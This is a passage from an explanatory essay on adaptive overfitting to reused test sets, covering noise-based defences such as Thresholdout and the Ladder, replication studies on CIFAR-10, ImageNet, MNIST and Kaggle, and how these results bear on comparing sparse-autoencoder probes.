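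The same reasoning suggests a rough way to judge a finished project. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes Arora and Zhang's proposal to estimate overfitting from how much information is needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test set. "The SAE with 16,000 latents and the highest L0 at layer 20" is a short description. A probe changed dozens of times in response to test scores would probably need a much longer one, and so could have overfit more.

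Adaptive use of a test set can also accumulate across research groups. Anyone who designs a new probing method after reading test results for the 113 tasks, and then evaluates it on the same test examples, adds another round of adaptive use.

Collecting a fresh test set for every probe would avoid the problem, but it would take far more examples. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, give formulas for how many test examples are needed. To keep every score within 5 points of its true value with 95% probability, a single probe needs 738 examples and a fixed list of 50 needs about 1,520. If each of the 50 probes depends on earlier scores and gets its own test set, the total is about 76,000.

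### Thresholdout

A less demanding defence is to add random noise to the scores. The majority-vote attack works only if the attacker can tell a labeling that scores 52% from one that scores 48%, and the noise hides that difference. According to results that Liu and colleagues review, well-chosen noise on every score lowers the worst-case error from √(K/n) to K^(1/4)/√n. For 50 tests on 300 examples, the error falls from 41 to 15 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

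Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout, which adds noise only when it has to reveal something. It sits between the researcher and the test set, which they call the holdout set, and it also has access to the training set. At the start, someone sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. Every time the researcher asks for a probe's accuracy, the algorithm goes through these steps:

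1. If the budget is used up, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the probe's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. Compare the gap between the two with the threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
4. If the gap is smaller, return the training accuracy. The researcher learns nothing about the holdout set except that the two scores roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout accuracy plus random noise, and take one unit off the budget.

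For example, with a threshold of 4 points, a probe that scores 88% in training and 86% on the holdout set would usually get the answer 88%. A probe that scores 95% in training and 86% on the holdout set would get something like 86.7%, and this would use up one unit of the budget. The noise limits overfitting by ensuring that no single holdout example has much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy. The number of queries can be exponential in n, as long as the number of probes that overfit the training set stays well below n².

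Dwork and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes. The attributes were random numbers and the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The simulated analyst followed a procedure that seemed sensible, computing each attribute's correlation with the label on the training and holdout sets and dropping the attribute if the correlations had different signs or if either was very weak. The analyst then predicted the label by adding up the attributes with the strongest training correlations, each with a plus or minus sign.

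With 500 attributes, this classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set. The agreement between the two scores is not evidence that the classifier generalizes, because the analyst had used both sets to pick the attributes. When the analyst could use the holdout set only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, the classifier essentially did not overfit to it. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because Thresholdout ignores gaps between the two scores that are smaller than the threshold.

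In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes carried a weak signal about the label, and Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier. The best possible classifier for these data is right about 61% of the time. In the first experiment, a classifier trained on pure noise had scored higher than that on the ordinary holdout set.

An SAE researcher could easily repeat the analyst's mistake, with latents in place of attributes. A k-sparse probe normally ranks latents using only the training examples, so the ranking doesn't bias the test accuracy. But a researcher might check which of the top latents also work on the test set, drop the ones that don't, and then report accuracy on the same test set. With 16,000 or more latents to choose from, some could pass this check by chance and inflate the reported accuracy.

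Thresholdout is hard to use on probing tasks because its guarantee requires far more data than they have. For 50 queries, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one unit, the theorem requires about 5 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these values for direct use, and their experiment worked with less noise than the theorem requires. Even so, 300 examples are very few. In simulations of a related method, Hardt found that noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack. With 300 examples, that standard deviation is 17 points, which would hide any realistic difference between two SAEs.

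A probe fitted to a few dozen examples also tends to classify them almost perfectly, so its training and holdout scores would almost always be far apart and the budget would soon run out. Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can replace the training score. A cross-validated score would work better here because it should usually be much closer to the holdout score.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that efficient methods that use randomness can answer about n² adaptive queries from n examples, and that no efficient method can answer many more. They also prove that an attacker with unlimited computing power can make any method without randomness fail after roughly n queries. This applies to reporting the exact test accuracy, which uses no randomness. According to *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness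 on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026), when the data are rich enough, randomised methods need at least the order of √K/α + 1/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to answer K adaptive queries to within an error of α, but it is still unknown whether that many suffice.

### The Ladder

Thresholdout is designed to answer every probe accurately. Blum and Hardt set a weaker goal, which is to give an accurate score for the best submission so far. They designed their algorithm, the Ladder, for machine learning competitions, where participants submit predictions repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The Ladder stores the best score it has released. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the participant doesn't find out how far the submission fell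 short.

This works because the score can improve only a few times. If each improvement must be at least 5 points, a score that starts at 50% can improve at most ten times, however many submissions there are. The participant therefore learns little about the test set, and the same counting argument applies. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best score is at most on the order of (ln(Kn)/n)^(1/3).

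For K = 50 and n = 300, this comes to 0.32 before constant factors, hardly better than the 0.41 for ordinary scoring. The advantage is larger with more tests. After 300 tests, √(K/n) reaches 1, the largest error possible, whereas the Ladder's figure would be 0.40 even after a million.

Blum and Hardt also ran the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. Ordinary scoring, as used by the competition company Kaggle, strongly inflated the final submission's score. The Ladder's score was no further off than the best score from the same number of random labelings. Under the Ladder, each new record makes the next one less likely, so the attacker soon stops receiving information. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this test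 shows only that the Ladder does no harm.

For these experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the current best by more than the standard error of the difference between the two. In the running example, where two SAE probes are each 85% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, this standard error is about 0.9 points, so a new SAE's probe would have to get at least three more of the 300 test examples right than the current best. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder, which is one possible reason why the worst case hasn't occurred on real benchmarks.

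Hardt later found an attack on the Ladder. An attacker who is sure of the answers to some easy examples deliberately gets many of them wrong at first, then corrects a few with each submission while guessing randomly on the hard examples. Each submission beats the last, so the Ladder keeps releasing scores, which also reveal how well the random guesses did. Hardt's improved version, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to the comparison and to the released score. This lowers the worst-case error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

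### When there are many ways to be best

The Ladder assumes a single ranking, and *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that its protection can fail without one. The paper studies benchmarks with several criteria, such as different tasks, which users may weight as they like. For example, three probes might have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. The second probe beats the first if both tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only the second task counts. A leaderboard that ranks by the plain average would never report the third as a new best, but one that supports every weighting has to reveal something about all three.

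Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the required test set size still grows only logarithmically with K. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Once that number is of the order of ln K, the required size grows as √K, as it does when every adaptive query needs an accurate answer.

They also attacked four real benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten criteria. Each submission sent every question to one of two models at random, and the attack combined the submissions by majority vote at the end. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the score on each criterion for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all criteria. The richer feedback roughly doubled the 90th-percentile gap between the leaderboard score and the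 score on held-out data, from 4.1 to 8.4 points on average over the benchmarks. The share of trials in which the attacker came first on the leaderboard but not on the held-out data rose from 49% to 95%.

The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than any SAE study is likely to make. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But SAEBench has eight metrics and the largest probing collection has 113 tasks, so a new SAE can easily get the best score on at least one of them. A researcher who follows up on every such result receives much more feedback from the test set than the Ladder would allow.

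## What newly collected test sets showed

The worst-case theory describes how much adaptive overfitting could occur. To measure how much has occurred, researchers rebuild a benchmark's test set by following the original procedure, score published models on it, and compare the results with the old scores. If some of the apparent progress exists only on the old test set, scores should drop the most for the models developed with the most tuning. Image recognition was a natural field to test because researchers had been reporting scores on the same few test sets for almost a decade.

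### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recreated the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, with new images. Their CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and it matches the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labeled the new images, because the creators of CIFAR-10 had paid students to label the originals.

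For ImageNet, the researchers downloaded photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the original images. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photographs and picked the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The workers also judged some of the original images, so the researchers could choose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. The new test set has ten images per class, or 10,000 in total.

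Every model tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows the percent accuracy of some of the models.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
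| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

The ImageNet drop is equivalent to about five years of progress, but the ranking hardly changed. To see what could have caused the drop, let A be a model's measured accuracy and T its true accuracy on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. Then

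A_old − A_new = (A_old − T_old) + (T_old − T_new) + (T_new − A_new)

The first bracket contains any adaptive overfitting to the old test set. The second is the difference in difficulty between the old and new images. The third is the sampling error of the new test set, which is at most about 1 point for 10,000 images, too little to explain a drop of 11 points. One model's results aren't enough to tell the first two brackets apart, so Recht and colleagues looked at how the drop varied across many models.

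### Why the slope counts against overfitting

Suppose a series of models improves by 10 points on the old test set, and 2 of those points come from fitting its particular images. If the new test set is equally difficult, the models improve by only 8 points on it, so a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy has a slope of 0.8. If all 10 points came from overfitting, the line would be flat.

Recht and colleagues found slopes above one. In percent, the best-fitting lines were

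CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The best CIFAR-10 model beat VGG by 5.4 points on the old test images and by 10.6 points on the new ones. Later models, whose designers had more old test scores to learn from, extended their lead on the new images.

A slope above one is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because harder images can produce it without help. A model with 98% accuracy gets few images wrong, so a moderate increase in difficulty costs it only a few points, whereas a model with 86% accuracy has many more borderline images to lose. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this, in which images vary in difficulty and classifiers vary in skill. It predicts a straight line after a change of scale:

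Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, then u = 1 and every classifier drops by the same amount on this scale.

The seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main table fit this well. All seven drop by 0.42 to 0.47, with no trend from the oldest method to the newest. Harder images alone could therefore explain a slope as steep as 1.69. The lack of a trend is still good evidence against growing overfitting, which would have made the newest models drop more. On ImageNet, the two oldest methods drop by about 0.32 and six newer ones by 0.34 to 0.36. That difference equals about one point of accuracy, so slight overfitting is possible there.

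Recht and colleagues note that their results don't exclude a form of overfitting that affects every model about equally. But AlexNet's developers had little chance to tune it on the test set. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021), the developers worked with ImageNet data from 2010 and submitted their paper before the 2012 contest began. AlexNet's accuracy still fell 12.5 points on the new test set, more than the best model's did, so most of the drop probably has another cause.

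The choice of images is a likely cause of the difference in accuracy. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original. When they took the ten most frequently selected images per class, it was 2.1 points above the original. Average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three new test sets depending on which photographs they included, although all three had correct labels.

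### A bias in the matching

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching had made the new ImageNet images harder. The cause resembles the selection bias from picking an SAE by a noisy score. A selection frequency is a rough estimate because only about ten workers judged each photograph. If nine out of ten pick a photograph, it may be one that 90% of all workers would pick, or one that 75% would pick but that these ten happened to favor.

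The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality check, but the new Flickr candidates had not, so a larger share of the candidates were mediocre photographs that could score well by luck. Matching the two groups on their observed frequencies therefore gave the new test set lower true frequencies than the original.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which workers pick the average original image 60% of the time and the average candidate 50% of the time. The true selection frequencies follow a Beta(3, 2) distribution for the originals and Beta(2, 2) for the candidates. After matching on the votes of n workers, a share n/(n + 4) of the new test set is distributed like the originals and the rest like the candidates. With ten workers, that share is 71%, and the new test set's true average frequency is 57% instead of 60%. Hiring more workers reduces this bias,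 but some remains with any finite number.

They then measured the frequencies again, showing each image to 40 new workers. Recht and colleagues had found average frequencies of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. The new measurement gave 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new images were harder to recognise. Both figures may have risen because the new workers had to meet stricter requirements, but these workers couldn't tell the original images from the new ones.

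The bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

| Method | Remaining accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| Original matching | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the new frequencies | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for bias (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
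| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points |

The last estimate has a margin of error of 1.5 points. The remainder could be due to adaptive overfitting, another difference between the images, or bias that the correction missed. For example, the statistical model doesn't account for some workers being stricter than others.

The correction makes heavy overfitting less plausible, because it leaves only 3.6 points to explain. But it also weakens the argument from the slope, because the corrected ImageNet slope is 1.01 with a margin of 0.09, which is no longer clearly above one. A slope of 0.92, which is within that margin, would mean that 8% of the progress on the old test set was not real. That would be about 2 of the 26 points that the best model in the table gained over AlexNet.

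### The lost MNIST digits

A test set rebuilt years later may be harder or easier than the original. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits and one of the oldest benchmarks in machine learning, allows a cleaner comparison. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, perhaps because computers were slow at the time. The other 50,000 were later lost.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the MNIST digits to their source archive and worked out how MNIST's creators had processed them. This let them reconstruct the 50,000 lost images, which no researcher could have tuned on. A small neural network trained on MNIST misclassified 0.82% of the official test set and 0.81% of the reconstruction of the same digits, so the reconstruction was accurate. The network misclassified 1.08% of the lost digits.

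The network's error rate was therefore about a third higher on the unused digits, a difference of only a quarter of a percentage point. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large if the 10,000 and 50,000 examples were independent, but they aren't fully independent because 48 people wrote half of the official test set.

Choosing settings on the official test set still worked. The same number of neighbours for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the same settings for a support vector machine, worked best on both the official test set and the lost digits. For a network with one hidden layer, 700 hidden units worked best on the official test set and 1,100 on the lost digits, but every size from 300 to 1,100 performed almost equally well.

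Yadav and Bottou attribute this to the advantage of comparing classifiers on the same examples. Suppose one classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. The first alone misclassifies 40 digits, and the second alone misclassifies 10. Only these 50 digits affect the comparison. If both classifiers were equally good, the difference between 40 and 10 would have a standard deviation of about √50, or 7. The actual difference is 30, large enough to stay significant at the 95% level even as one of 4,545 planned comparisons.

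The error rate of a single classifier is much less reliable. After only 50 experiments, the corrected 95% interval around the first classifier's 2% error rate extends half a percentage point on each side, so it includes the other classifier's 1.7%. A test set can therefore remain useful for ranking clearly different classifiers long after its scores have become unreliable. This doesn't help with near-ties, such as the networks with 300 to 1,100 hidden units.

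### Kaggle's private test sets

Kaggle competitions provide the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. Kaggle splits each test set into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for both without knowing which examples are in which part, and they see only their public score until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. If the split is random, the two parts are equally hard on average, so public scores that are consistently higher than private ones suggest overfitting.

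*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most, public and private scores were nearly the same. Of the 34 scored by accuracy, 29 had average differences within about 2 points, some positive and some negative, as chance would produce.

The researchers also looked at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. Public and private accuracy matched closely in two of the four largest accuracy competitions. In the other two, they differed by about a percentage point, with public accuracy higher in one and private accuracy higher in the other. More submissions had a statistically significant gap than chance would explain, especially among the top 10%, and teams' first submissions were the least affected. This pattern fits mild overfitting, although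 the test wrongly treated submissions as independent. With tens of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

Five accuracy competitions had larger gaps.

| Competition | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | The split wasn't random |
| Decoding brain recordings | Recordings from only seven people, and the split wasn't random |
| Text detection | 90 public and 210 private examples |
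| Machine learning month | 209 public and 209 private examples |
| Review sentiment | 400 public and 100 private examples |

Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. Small test sets can produce gaps by chance. If a classifier is 85% accurate and each part of the test set has 209 examples, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. All participants share the same split, so the effect of an unlucky one doesn't average out over thousands of submissions. But overfitting should also be easiest on a very small test set, and the noise makes it impossible to tell whether any occurred in these competitions. The reassuring result therefore applies mainly to large test sets. The researchers tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against adaptive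 overfitting.

Individual participants can still overfit badly enough to lose places. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition to detect Higgs bosons in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its public results had a sharp peak that its private results lacked. The top ten were close together, though, and a small random difference can move a team several places, so a fall in rank isn't always a sign of overfitting. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, uses the private rankings because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

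### Language benchmarks and contaminated training data

Language models raise another problem, called contamination, because their training data may contain the test questions. A model can memorise answers from a website even if its developers never looked at a test score. Developers can also overfit to a test set without contamination, by choosing among many models according to their scores on it. A new test set lowers the score in both cases, so the drop alone doesn't reveal the cause.

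In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published GSM1k, a set of new school arithmetic problems written to match GSM8k, an older benchmark that developers had used heavily. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. Repeated use of test scores may also have contributed.

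The image studies are easier to interpret in this respect because most of those models learned from a fixed training set that was separate from the test images. But labels can leak in other fields too. In a Kaggle competition on cancer treatment, the organisers needed a second test set after a team found the first one, with its labels, on a public website.

*MS MARCO* (2021) comes closer to testing the reuse of scores on a language task. The benchmark ranks systems by how well they find relevant documents, using 5,793 public queries. Participants also ran their systems on 45 additional queries that they could not use for tuning. The system ranked first on the public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on the additional ones, depending on the scoring measure. Mild selection bias would produce a drop like this, but 45 queries are too few to rule out chance.

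### Competing models make the same mistakes

The mild results could have several explanations at once. One is that benchmark models are so similar that there are fewer distinct scores to choose from. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* measured this similarity for 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

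These numbers translate into the correlation ρ between the models' errors:

1 − ρ = (1 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.4

So ρ is about 0.6, and the expected inflation of the best score is √0.4, or 63%, of what it would be with independent errors. Errors are almost equally correlated among CIFAR-10 networks from an automated search for good networks. Twenty networks chosen at random from that search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average agreement of 97.5%, whereas independent errors would give an agreement of about 94%. They agreed more than the ImageNet models did because they were more accurate.

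The paper also proves how many models researchers can test before the scores become unreliable. With 50,000 images and models that are about 76% accurate, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% probability that every score is within 1 point of its true value for up to 257,397 models. An agreement of 85% between the models raises that number about fourfold. The practical gain is small, because even without that agreement, testing four times as many models would widen the 1-point margin by only about 5%.

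Under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and that the models make independent mistakes on the rest, the guarantee covers far more models, about 100 million. The assumption is partly realistic, since all 66 models got the same 28% of the ImageNet images right. But they also all failed on another 5%, so their mistakes on hard images were not independent. The paper suggests that this makes the true limit even higher, but Arora and Zhang object that the assumption is hard to verify.

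These counts all apply to a list of models fixed in advance. An adaptive search needs a much longer list, so a limit of 100 million is less excessive than it seems.

### Many classes make overfitting harder

Feldman and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the number of classes. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 labels is right for about one image in a thousand, so the score of a random labeling reveals very little about any one image. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to overfit by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, and for their own attack it grows with the square of that number.

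Their attack on ImageNet gained 3 points only by getting around this obstacle. When they used a good model's predictions to guide the attack, the gain was 0.4 points. Attacking only the 10,000 images the model was least confident about raised the gain to 1.4 points. To reach 3 points, they also had to limit each guess to the model's two most likely labels, which turns a problem with 1,000 classes into one with two.

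This explanation can't be complete. Arora and Zhang point out that the proof relies on an unnatural distribution of labels, so its relevance to real datasets is unclear. It also doesn't easily explain the Kaggle results. Forty of the competitions were yes-or-no tasks scored by AUC, and they too showed little overfitting, apart from a few with flawed splits or other irregularities. However, Roelofs and colleagues had only overall scores for these competitions, so they couldn't calculate how much of the remaining variation was noise.

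### Published models have short descriptions

Arora and Zhang attribute this to how little information the recipe for a typical published model contains about the test set. They measure that information by counting the bits needed to describe the model to an imagined expert referee who knows nothing discovered since the test set was created. Describing a technique that was standard before then takes only a few words. Batch normalization came later and needs a full description, because it may have become popular through its success on this test set. The referee trains the model from new random starting weights, so the description doesn't have to include its millions of parameters.

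If the description has b bits and the test set has n examples, then with probability 1 − δ

true error ≤ test error + √(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)(b + log₂(C/δ))/n)

Solving the equation for p gives the upper limit on the true error, where C is the maximum description length allowed. The result follows from the union bound, since there are at most 2^b descriptions of length b.

ResNet-152, an influential image model, can be described in 426 bits. Its top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label isn't among its five best guesses, was 4.49% on the old test set. With C = 5,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, the true error is at most 7.39%. The model may have overfitted by up to 2.9 percentage points, but the bound doesn't show that it overfitted at all.

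The 426-bit description is written for a referee who already knows AlexNet, and its length is counted at one bit per character of English. If the referee also has to learn AlexNet's training methods, and each word counts as 10 bits, the description grows to 1,032 bits and the limit on the true error rises to 9.49%. Even then, overfitting could account for at most 5 points. The average model in Recht and colleagues' study lost 8.2 points of top-5 accuracy on the new ImageNet images, so if ResNet-152 lost about as much, at least 3 of those points must have come from something else.

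## Whether those findings carry over to sparse autoencoder comparisons

The studies that rebuilt test sets examined models whose developers had made their choices years earlier, and nobody knows exactly how much tuning each model had received. In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues instead deliberately tuned models on test data and measured the effect. Three of their five tasks are close to the ones in SAE probing studies.

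### Tuning on test data on purpose

CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a small artificial relative of MNIST, test the recognition of images and signals. The other three benchmarks are yes-or-no language tasks. RTE asks whether one text implies another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. Fregonara and colleagues took eight neural networks for each benchmark and went through these steps 30 times with each network:

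1. Draw new training, validation and test sets from a pool of examples, with the validation and test sets equal in size.
2. Train 30 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed.
3. Find the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy.
4. Subtract the first model's test accuracy from the second's.

This took 36,000 models in all. The difference in step 4 is the inflation from tuning on test data. Because the validation and test sets have the same size and source, both rules pick equally good models on average, so the difference also estimates selection bias. The two rules' picks also performed about equally well on 2,000 newer CIFAR-10 images, where the models picked on validation data averaged 86.16% accuracy and those picked on test data averaged 86.12%.

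The values in the table are in percentage points, averaged over the eight networks. Run-to-run noise is the standard deviation of a validation-tuned network's test accuracy across the 30 repetitions.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation | Lowest and highest | Run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.25 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.88 |
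| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 2.18 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.34 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 2.26 |

The inflation was smaller than the noise for 35 of the 40 network-benchmark pairs. Fregonara and colleagues take this as a sign that the inflation is mild, but the comparison makes it look slightly milder than it is, because averaging over runs reduces noise but not inflation.

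The expected-maximum formula overestimated the inflation in these searches. For 30 equally good configurations with independent errors, it predicts 4.2 points on RTE and 0.5 points on CIFAR-10. The actual inflation was between a quarter and a half of the prediction on all five benchmarks, presumably because the configurations shared many errors and some were clearly better than others. If SAE configurations behave similarly, the measured accuracy of the best of 50 on 300 test examples would be too high by roughly 1 to 2 points, instead of the 4.6 points the formula predicts.

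On CIFAR-10, test tuning and validation tuning picked equally accurate models in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same model, so test tuning gave no advantage in those runs. On MRPC, they picked equally accurate models in only 13% of runs. A sweep over SAE dictionary sizes is probably more like MRPC, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that size made little difference to probing scores. A sweep over L0 may have a clearer winner, because higher values worked better in their study. On MNIST-1D and the language tasks, test tuning had a detectable advantage over validation tuning even with only three configurations.

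### When everyone tunes on the test set

An inflated score does less harm if every competing score is inflated by the same amount. To test this, Fregonara and colleagues ranked the eight networks on each benchmark by their average accuracy over the 30 runs. When they tuned all the networks on test data, only two of the 40 overtook a network that had ranked above it under validation tuning. When they tuned one network on test data and the others on validation data, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one other network.

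Both changes in the fair comparison were swaps between neighbours, which were 0.14 points apart on CoLA and 0.30 points apart on MRPC. Across the five benchmarks, eight pairs of neighbours were within 0.3 points of each other, and only these two swapped, while none of the 27 pairs with larger gaps did.

A typical study doesn't average over 30 repetitions, so its rankings are less stable than these. Within a single run, tuning everything on test data changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs, depending on the benchmark. Two validation-tuned runs differed more, in the order of 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. For a researcher who trains everything once, ordinary noise is therefore a bigger risk than test tuning, if every competitor is tuned in the same way.

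Even with equal search budgets, some networks gained more than others. On RTE, tuning on the test set raised the strongest network's score by 1.3 points and the weakest network's by 2.8. The ranking stayed the same because the weakest network was almost 6 points behind the next one. With a gap of 1 point, the extra inflation could have changed the order.

Fregonara and colleagues used only random search, which doesn't learn from earlier results, and they warn that manual tuning or a smarter search algorithm could overfit more. More overfitting was possible, since models they trained directly on the test examples reached 99% to 100% accuracy. For one network, they tried 100 configurations instead of 30 and still found little inflation. But they also enlarged the test set to 10,000 examples, so this result is weak evidence about a large search on a small test set.

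### How closely SAE comparisons resemble these benchmarks

ImageNet's 50,000 test images limited how much selection could inflate its scores, but a single SAE probing task has far fewer test examples. The 113 tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues have at least 100 test examples each and 1,945 on average. Most are therefore much closer in size to RTE or CoLA than to ImageNet, and a researcher who searches for the best SAE on one of them should expect inflation similar to that on RTE or CoLA. Making one choice for the whole collection is much safer, because the 113 test sets together contain about 220,000 examples.

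Binary labels are a smaller worry than the worst-case theory suggests. The formula for the best of a fixed list depends only on accuracy, test set size and how often the configurations agree, not on the number of classes. The number of classes matters when a researcher keeps redesigning the probe in response to test scores, because the researcher can learn more about the labels from each score when there are fewer classes. ImageNet's advantage is also smaller than its 1,000 classes imply. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the labels that remain plausible for an image given a good model's predictions, and often there are just a few. The most direct evidence comes from the three yes-or-no language tasks, including CoLA, which is also one of the 113 SAE tasks. Rankings on these tasks held up well under random search.

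Choosing a configuration separately for each task is riskier, because averaging over tasks doesn't remove the inflation. Fregonara and colleagues tuned separately on each of five benchmarks, and the inflation averaged about 1 point. If an SAE study picks the best layer or dictionary for each task by its test score, its results could show a false advantage of similar size over a method tuned on validation data.

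The clearest difference between SAE comparisons and the reassuring studies is that SAE comparisons have smaller margins. The ImageNet models that kept their order on new images were often many points apart. SAE designs are often separated by a point or less, and Chanin found that for some probing metrics, gaps that small are within the benchmark's noise. In the controlled experiment on test tuning, the pairs that swapped order were nearly tied, so the finding that rankings survive such tuning doesn't help much with SAEs.

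### Whether SAE configurations make the same mistakes

Similar errors probably do protect SAE sweeps. All the probes in a sweep depend on the same language model and usually learn from the same training examples, and SAEs at the same layer reconstruct the same activations. If one probe misclassifies an obscure athlete because the language model has no information about him, the others probably will too.

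Other hyperparameter searches offer some support for this. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with random settings and saved ten checkpoints of each. Among the 1,235 checkpoints that were at least 50% accurate, pairs agreed much more often than their accuracies alone would predict. The paper leaves open whether the same is true outside image classification.

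SAE probes could be less alike, particularly when each is limited to one latent. Two SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different dictionaries, and because of feature splitting, one probe might use a latent for sport while another uses a latent for basketball. These two probes would fail on different texts. Probes with 128 latents should agree more, because they can combine several narrow latents to cover the concept.

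The SAE studies discussed so far don't appear to report how often their configurations agree, but this is simple to measure. The researcher saves which examples each configuration's probe classified correctly, then counts, for each pair of configurations, how often both were right or both were wrong. The calculation used for the ImageNet models converts this agreement into ρ, the correlation between the two configurations' errors.

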